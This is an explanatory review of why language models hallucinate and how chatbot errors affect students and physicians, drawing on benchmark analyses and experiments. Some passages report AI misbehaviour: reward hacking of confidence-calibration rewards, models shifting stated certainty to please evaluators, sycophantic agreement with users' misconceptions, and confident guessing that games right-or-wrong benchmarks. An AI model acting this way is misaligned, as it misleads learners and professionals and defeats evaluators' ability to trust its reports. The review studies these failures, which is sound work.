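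Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear often in training data. Kalai and colleagues also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relation between errors, singletons and calibration.

The singleton bound explains invented references less well. References to a publication usually appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other publications, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means the bound explains little about the type of error that students and lawyers have most reason to fear.

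Some errors have causes other than rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat mistakes from their training data, but the theorem doesn't cover these because it assumes the data contain no errors.

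### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Post-training removes many of a base model's errors, and it could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of making the rest. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can only help the score, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

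Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *q* of being right then expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident. Suppose it is 60% sure:

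| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip. Its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors.

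A model can be more accurate than another and still make far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

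In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, the method improved every model's score, whatever the penalty for an error.

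Stating the rule helped even without that method. With a penalty of one point, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

Newer models may do better. Based on its AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.2 would score roughly 43 points per hundred questions at a penalty of 3, but well below zero at a penalty of 9. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and nobody told the model about these penalties.

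It is hard to dispute that guessing can raise a model's benchmark score. It is less certain that benchmarks are why models still guess, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers might also discourage models from abstaining because users dislike it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for wrong answers might not do so in ordinary conversation.

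Their proposal also penalizes false answers rather than unsupported ones, so the right treaty date with an invented article would get full marks unless the grader also checked the article. A lucky guess would also get full marks. Penalties make guessing less attractive, but they don't reward a model for showing why its answer is right.

Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately can encourage wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is 60% sure of its answer and states 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.76. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 1. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence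 reward hacking. They found that it can arise in practical datasets, and they describe how to design rewards that resist it.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

A rival explanation is that hallucinations come from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer relates words only to other words, while people understand words through their life in the world. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and do not prove a theorem.

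Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a request to explain how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. A model may answer as if the lessons took place, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born, and the same model will often give the right dates if asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to added checks that hide the problem without fixing it. This explanation makes their account hard to test, since they could explain away any improvement in the same way.

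They also write that there is "no option within the architecture to suspend, defer, or decline", which is true only in the narrow sense that the network always produces another token. A model can still output "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The theorem about base models applies to any system that closely fits the distribution of its training text, not just to transformers, so changing the architecture alone wouldn't avoid it.

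Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do have a proof, and it covers every computable model, whatever its architecture or training. It uses a technique called diagonalization. List all the models and all the questions, and define the right answer to each question as something other than what the corresponding model says. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

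| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Right answer | no | yes | yes |

The right answers reverse the entries in bold, so each model gets at least one question wrong. The full proof extends this to an infinite list of models, and in a variant every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Cossio and others have taken the result to mean that developers can manage hallucinations but never eliminate them.

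But Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers in their proof so that the models fail. They show that for every model there is some possible set of truths it would get wrong, not that it gets the actual date of the Treaty of Tordesillas wrong. To apply the result to real facts, they say that their formal world is part of the real one, which is the weakest step in their argument. Their case is stronger for certain problems in logic that no program can solve correctly in every case. Even then, a program that is allowed to decline doesn't have to state a falsehood.

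Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", but that world need not be ours. They also say their general theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a similar proof but doesn't exempt models that decline to answer, because it counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is a reasonable way to measure usefulness, but a student who reads "I don't know" hasn't been told anything false.

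Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. For example, if someone picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, the chance of picking a number greater than 20 is about one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

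Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct examples that resemble users' questions. The method in their proof memorizes answers to all the short questions. They don't recommend using it in practice. Even with only the letters of the English alphabet and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, so no developer could collect enough data. Their result shows that the diagonal proof can't explain why today's models make errors, and that the explanation must lie in the data or the training methods.

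A model that replies "I don't know" to everything also avoids the bound on base models' errors. Its error rate is zero, but the theorem still holds because δ is large when the model's output no longer resembles the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a post-trained system that would make no errors because it would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

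Such a system would be of limited use. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the valid range. These proofs leave open the possibility of a model that rarely says anything false, but it may have to leave many questions unanswered. They don't settle whether developers can, in practice, train a model to abstain on the right ones.

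### Why guesses sound certain

A model could guess and make clear that it is guessing, but tests that ignore wording give it no reason to do so.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a weak relation between GPT-4's wording and its certainty. This evidence is early, from November 2024 with additions in March 2025. To measure assertiveness, they collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. Fourteen people rated how assertive the texts sounded, and the researchers trained models to predict the ratings. At first, a version of GPT-4o predicted them most accurately, with less than half the error of earlier methods. In the 2025 additions, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters did better still on types of text it wasn't trained on.

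GPT-4 gave an explanation and an uncertainty score with each verdict on a political statement. The researchers adjusted these scores to fit its actual accuracy and treated the result as its internal certainty. This certainty correlated only weakly with how assertive the explanations sounded, at 0.3, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together and 0 means no such relation. When certainty was low, the explanations tended to sound too assertive.

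Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 467 people in the United States to check whether the measure matched what readers notice. Each person rated four explanations from 0 to 10. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, but only 0.05 with the model's internal certainty. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 0.55 and 0.064.) For the explanations written to sound least assertive, the correlation between predicted and human ratings was only 0.05.

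The survey's very low figure for certainty overstates the problem. For each explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive version and a less assertive one, so much of the variation in wording had nothing to do with how certain GPT-4 was. The 0.3 from the original explanations is a fairer estimate, but it is also imperfect, because the "internal" certainty is an adjusted version of a score the model wrote down, not a direct reading of its probabilities. The study also covers only one old model and one kind of task.

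Anthropic found confident guesses in Claude Opus 5, which suggests that the problem persists. The 2026 tests with penalties also suggest this, although they measure whether models answer, not how certain they sound.

Post-training probably contributes. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if rewards favor long and confident answers over accurate ones, training pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. Many developers use language models as graders, and these tend to score longer answers higher and can miss subtle errors. A precise but false date may then receive a higher reward than an honest "some time in the 1490s".

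### Agreement with the user

Rewards based on human preferences can also teach a model to agree with people, whether or not they are correct, if the people who compare answers during training tend to prefer the one that matches their own view. Researchers call this sycophancy. A student who writes "I'm fairly sure the treaty was signed in 1492" may get a confident yes from a model that would have answered 1494 to a neutral question. The request about Aristotle and Galileo poses a similar problem, since the easiest way to be helpful is to accept the false premise.

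Sycophancy can affect how certain an answer sounds as well as its content. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) cites several studies in which models adjusted their certainty to what an evaluator seemed to prefer. It also notes that small changes in incentives, such as praising caution or confident brevity, can change how many errors are hedged, even when the questions are equally difficult. These findings show that models change their wording in response to social cues, but not how much of the false information in ordinary conversations comes from models agreeing with users.

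Most test questions are worded neutrally, so a model could abstain at the right times on a test that penalizes wrong answers and still agree with a student who sounds sure. The student may then take the reply as independent confirmation, when the model has only repeated the student's guess.

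## What happens to students when a chatbot's answers contain errors?

A false answer does a student little harm if the student notices it in time. Two experiments on chatbot errors, presented at the same conference in July 2025, seem to have conflicting results. In one, a chatbot's errors cut learners' scores on practice problems by more than half. In the other, learners whose feedback always contained errors still improved more than learners who had no feedback.

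### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adults learning introductory statistics online. The learners worked through practice problems and could ask a chatbot for help at any time. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics. The learners could also use an online textbook and search engines. They could report problems with a button under every reply and earn a small bonus for doing so.

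Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at a task.

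Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a learner that extreme values affect the median more than the mean. If the next problem asks which average better describes incomes in a town with one billionaire, the learner will probably choose the mean. The low scores may therefore partly reflect people applying what the chatbot had just told them, and the scores don't measure how many would still believe it a month later. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though a gap of at least 30 points would be hard to explain by those differences alone.

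Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to protect a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot was more reliable than they were, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

People with less experience with chatbots and people who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. Li suggests that instructors might keep chatbots out of the first lessons on a concept and introduce them when students are preparing for a test, but the experiment didn't test this.

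### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. All the learners worked on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of the feedback texts for one group, half for another and all for the third. The fourth group got no feedback. To measure learning, they compared learners' scores on the same questions before and after each lesson.

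The group with accurate feedback and the group with errors in every text both gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The published summary reports no significant gain for the group with errors in half the texts. The group with errors in every text was more confused and spent longer on the problems than the group without feedback. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing that it was wrong.

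The summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. According to one sentence, learners rated the always-wrong feedback the most useful, but according to another, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The study can't support a conclusion about usefulness until this contradiction is resolved.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought harder as a result. The ratings and the extra time fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the experiment didn't vary how much effort learners made. Another possible explanation is that feedback with an error still contained a good deal of correct mathematics. For example, a worked solution can start with the right equation and contain a mistake only in the last line.

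### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Answered questions on request | Gave feedback on problems |
| Errors | Planted factual errors about the topic | Hallucinations in none, half or all of the feedback |
| Compared with | A chatbot without errors | No feedback |
| Measure | Accuracy on practice problems | Gain between identical tests |
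| Result | 25–30% correct, against 60–66% | Always-wrong feedback beat no feedback |

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, whereas Steinbach and colleagues' main result compares faulty feedback with none. Both results could hold if faulty help is better than no help but worse than accurate help. The summary of the mathematics study doesn't report a direct test between accurate and always-wrong feedback, so it doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

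Incorrect AI explanations can be worse than none. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having no explanation. AACE Endocrine AI (2026) notes that the explanations were either fully correct or fully incorrect, which may exaggerate the effect compared with real AI output that mixes the two.

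How often the errors occur may also matter. A student who gets mostly good answers has less reason to doubt the next one than a student who gets wrong feedback on every problem. The weak result for the group with errors in half its feedback fits this idea. It is still conjecture, since the groups were small and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a group learned nothing.

The type of task may affect how easily a learner can check an answer. If feedback says that *x* = 4 solves 2*x* + 3 = 15, a learner can put 4 into the equation, get 11 and see that the answer is wrong. A learner can't use a similar calculation to check a definition of the median. This is also conjecture, because neither experiment gave the same learners both kinds of task.

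Prior knowledge helped learners in both experiments, but in different ways. In the statistics study, the errors did more harm to people who knew less. In the mathematics study, people who knew more were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge didn't significantly change the effect of the feedback on learning. Differences in knowledge between the two groups might explain some of the conflict between the results, but the studies used different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

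The best-supported explanation is that the mathematics errors were easier to notice. Learners rated the mathematics feedback as less accurate, whereas most of the statistics learners failed to report the errors. But accuracy ratings and error reports measure different things, since a person can feel that feedback is unreliable without identifying a mistake.

Older research on learning also supports this explanation. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which students who engaged with and corrected wrong solutions understood a topic more deeply than students who studied only correct ones. A student can't correct a solution without realizing it is wrong. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) considers the related idea of a "productive" tutor error, which a student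 catches and learns from, but still aims to minimize false feedback.

### Errors in feedback on a real exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines errors that were naturally occurring rather than planted. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took a mock exam with 38 exercises. GPT-4 gave them feedback on each answer, using correct solutions supplied by the lecturers. One researcher read all 2,389 feedback texts, and another checked those that seemed to contain errors.

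They found at least one error in 167 texts, or 7%, which is between two and three faulty texts for the average student. Of those texts, 137 were feedback on wrong answers. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with less than 3% of the feedback on right ones, so students who got an exercise wrong were about four times as likely to get faulty feedback on it.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into those that students could easily notice and those that sound convincing. One exercise asked students what a coefficient of 0.3021 meant in a regression that predicted spending on vacations from a household's income. Ten students correctly answered that each extra euro of income went with about 0.30 euros more spending, but GPT-4 marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right answer. Most students would see that the amounts are the same, though an unsure student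 might not. In another exercise, about cats and dogs, the feedback mentioned birds and fish.

The convincing errors included eight explanations that confused ordinal variables, whose values have an order (such as school grades), with nominal variables, whose values have none (such as eye color). In another exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but 30 feedback texts treated it as the number of children. A first-year student could easily believe either explanation and repeat it in the real exam.

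This division is the researchers' own judgment, since they didn't test which errors the students noticed. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of the respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as rather or very useful. Most of the feedback may have been good, but the rating also means that the errors didn't put many students off. The GPT-4 version was from June 2023, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same exam.

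### Errors that agree with the student

A student who is sure of an answer has reason to recheck it if a tutor rejects it, but little reason if the tutor accepts it. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, surveyed and interviewed students who used an AI grader for exercises that asked them to explain computer code in plain English. According to the summary of the results in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the grader's mistakes were particularly harmful when it accepted wrong answers, because students found those mistakes harder to detect.

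Language model tutors seem prone to misjudging solutions. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* tested seven of them on propositional logic, using 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback. The models almost always recognized the best possible steps, but they too often accepted incorrect solutions and rejected valid ones that weren't the best available.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) studied how computer science students reacted to tutors they believed to be human or AI. Participants usually played down errors by either kind of tutor, especially if the tutor acknowledged and corrected them. One student wrote that a piece of code copied a list while "disposing non-string variables". The code actually removed the strings, but the AI tutor marked the answer as conceptually correct. The student noticed the mistake only after the tutor showed some model answers, and then excused it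 by saying "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess". When a tutor believed to be human wrongly rejected another student's answer and then reversed the decision, that student replied that humans make mistakes.

Sycophancy can produce the same kind of error in conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning tried to find problems in two small programs. Each program trained a model to sort examples into two classes and contained four planted mistakes, such as data in which one class was ten times as common as the other. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

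Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another model with access to the solutions inferred what the student believed and which beliefs were wrong. The sycophantic chatbot then endorsed the misconceptions, while the other corrected them. Bo and colleagues quizzed the students before and after each task to see whether their beliefs changed.

The students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse on the task when they used the sycophantic chatbot. They relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree, but more often followed irrelevant or incorrect advice from the sycophantic one. Yet they rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

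These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot. The researchers designed the two chatbots to differ as much as possible whenever a student had a misconception, and a normal chatbot has no helper that has seen the solutions. The sample was also small. But the study shows that good ratings from students are weak evidence that a chatbot has helped them, because the students couldn't tell which one had misled them.

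### How students and teachers look for errors

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognize hallucinations. Slightly more than half of the useful comments described judging the answer by how it looked, often by noticing that it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Other students became suspicious when an answer was too long or too general, or had no sources.

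The remaining 46% of comments described checking. In about 70% of these, students consulted an outside source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, or tested the answer directly, such as by running the code. In the other 30%, students went back to the same model and asked the question again, requested a source or asked how confident it was.

Asking a chatbot the same question again can reveal that it was guessing, as tests by Kalai and colleagues showed, but it can also repeat the false answer. If a student asks for a source, it can invent one. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments about hallucinations they had seen concerned wrong or nonexistent sources.

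Judging an answer by its appearance is riskier, because it works best on the least harmful errors. A fluent explanation that confuses two types of variable doesn't look out of place the way birds do in an exercise about cats and dogs. The survey also can't show how well any of these methods work, since students can describe only the hallucinations they caught. And these were advanced students in a technical subject, who could run a program to see whether it worked, a test that a beginner in history doesn't have.

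In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but their trust helped them when it was correct. General advice to be skeptical is therefore hard to get right, because a student who doubts everything also loses the benefit of the good answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since tested changes to the chatbot itself in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

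Teachers are divided on how serious the problem is. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators and six educational technology providers between November 2023 and February 2024. The providers concentrated on technical harms, including hallucinations, toxic content and privacy violations. The educators felt best equipped to deal with these harms and worried more about others, such as students learning less or school systems becoming more unequal. Most of the educators already viewed language models positively, so they may not be typical.

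*Balancing beliefs* surveyed trainee teachers, and 29 of them (39%) raised the risk that students would receive biased or false information. One compared ChatGPT to a student trying to reach a word count instead of looking for accurate information.

A teacher can correct an error in class, but the learners in the statistics experiment used the chatbot alone, and most didn't notice its errors. Teachers may also miss errors in work they review. In an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, teachers reviewed identical student work with a score labeled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the unfairness remaining in the grade was 22% larger under the AI label. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Dolan's (2026)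 *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* reports that the teachers said they distrusted AI, so teachers' descriptions of their own vigilance may not reliably reflect what they do.

### Harm from correct answers

Students can also learn less because a chatbot does the work for them, even if everything it writes is true. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Once they lost access to it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this loss. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, 120 students learned about AI and machine learning either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%.

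Neither study deliberately included false answers, so neither measures the harm errors cause. A perfectly accurate chatbot would have prevented the losses in the statistics experiment, but it could still leave students unable to solve a problem on their own. Accurate help doesn't always have that effect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, those who received ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems had an average learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help.

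### Do the misconceptions last?

Steinbach and colleagues call for research on long-term effects, which their own tests before and after each lesson couldn't measure. Studies of memory and misinformation give some reason for concern. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. For some of them, the AI mixed false details with true ones, which increased false memories of the article. The researchers tested people in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether those false memories last.

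*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that false information from AI influenced people's later reasoning, and that this influence did not differ significantly from that of false information written by humans. Corrections may not fully undo it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes a continued-influence effect, which psychologists have long observed: information tends to keep affecting memory and reasoning even after people learn that it is false.

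Research on other kinds of misinformation suggests that a student whose exam feedback confused ordinal and nominal variables might remain partly confused after a lecturer explains the difference. Researchers don't yet seem to have checked this by planting errors in a chatbot's lessons and testing the learners weeks later.

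## What happens to professional decisions when the model's advice is wrong?

A trial in Pakistan suggests that expertise only partly protects professionals from a model's wrong advice, even after they have studied how language models fail. They should still be harder to mislead than students, because they know the subject and can often check an answer.

### Physicians who received planted errors

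*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the model's advice unchanged for half the physicians, and for the other half they inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

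Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnostic reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

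*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, which was optional, so some physicians in the group with planted errors probably never saw them. Both groups also had sound advice on three of the six cases. If the errors did harm only where they appeared, the loss on the other three cases was about twice the average across all six, or 28 points.

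The sample was small, and the model's advice contained errors in half the cases, probably far more than a good model would make on cases like these. More seriously, every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the results show that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs, which leave the size and duration of the harm unclear.

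### When the right diagnosis is missing

A model can also give a physician bad advice by leaving out the right answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience. Each physician diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally after reading its reasoning.

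Physicians just out of residency and senior physicians from other fields improved significantly after seeing the list, but blood specialists, who had started well ahead, did not. The four groups then no longer differed significantly.

These gains depended on the list containing the correct diagnosis. When it didn't (a "biased" response, in Yu and colleagues' terms), physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times higher than when the list was right, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The measure also combines physicians who were wrong and stayed wrong with those who abandoned a correct diagnosis. Some physicians were bound not to improve, because the list didn't contain the right answer. The study is good evidence that incorrect lists removed the benefit, but weaker evidence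 that they made physicians' answers worse. Showing the model's reasoning didn't help.

### Trials in which advice helped

In kidney medicine, model advice greatly improved diagnostic accuracy. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex written cases to 97 participants, three quarters of them nephrologists. One group worked without AI. The other group recorded their own diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The right diagnosis was among the participants' top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it.

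GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the participants left much correct advice unused. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. The opposite error seemed very rare, because only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

That last result is probably less reassuring than it looks, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and there was no bad advice to resist. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were correct, which would be roughly 70 if the group gave half of the trial's 556 answers. Physicians were also allowed to list three diagnoses, so they could add the model's suggestion without dropping the correct one.

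Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested advice during a conversation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 of these, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment. The physician's first choice was also right more often, at 57.0% against 47.8%, but that difference could be chance. (The affiliations on the paper include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.)

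The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the physicians couldn't see it. This let Cusacovich and colleagues measure how often physicians make the same mistake as the assistant without its influence. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave its diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where they could see it and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where they couldn't. Many of the errors that look like deference to the assistant were therefore ones physicians would have made anyway. The difference between the two rates suggests over-reliance but wasn't statistically significant.

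Other trials range from no clear benefit to a very large one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when physicians had access to GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%, as Sánchez reports. Qazi's team had run an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 physicians trained in AI. This one did have a comparison group, and Bentegeac and colleagues give the results as 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without.

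The results vary partly because physicians working without a model could use conventional reference sources in the trial by Goh and colleagues. They could not in the nephrology and primary care studies, so those studies probably overstate what a model would add to ordinary practice.

These results show the average effect of advice that was mostly right, so they don't contradict the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which much of the advice contained planted errors.

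### Wrong answers that seem to have support

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined both effects in the same people. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own.

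Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians took passages on the right subject as proof of the answer.

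These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary citation quality. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted a citation because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adding citations alone will help professionals catch errors.

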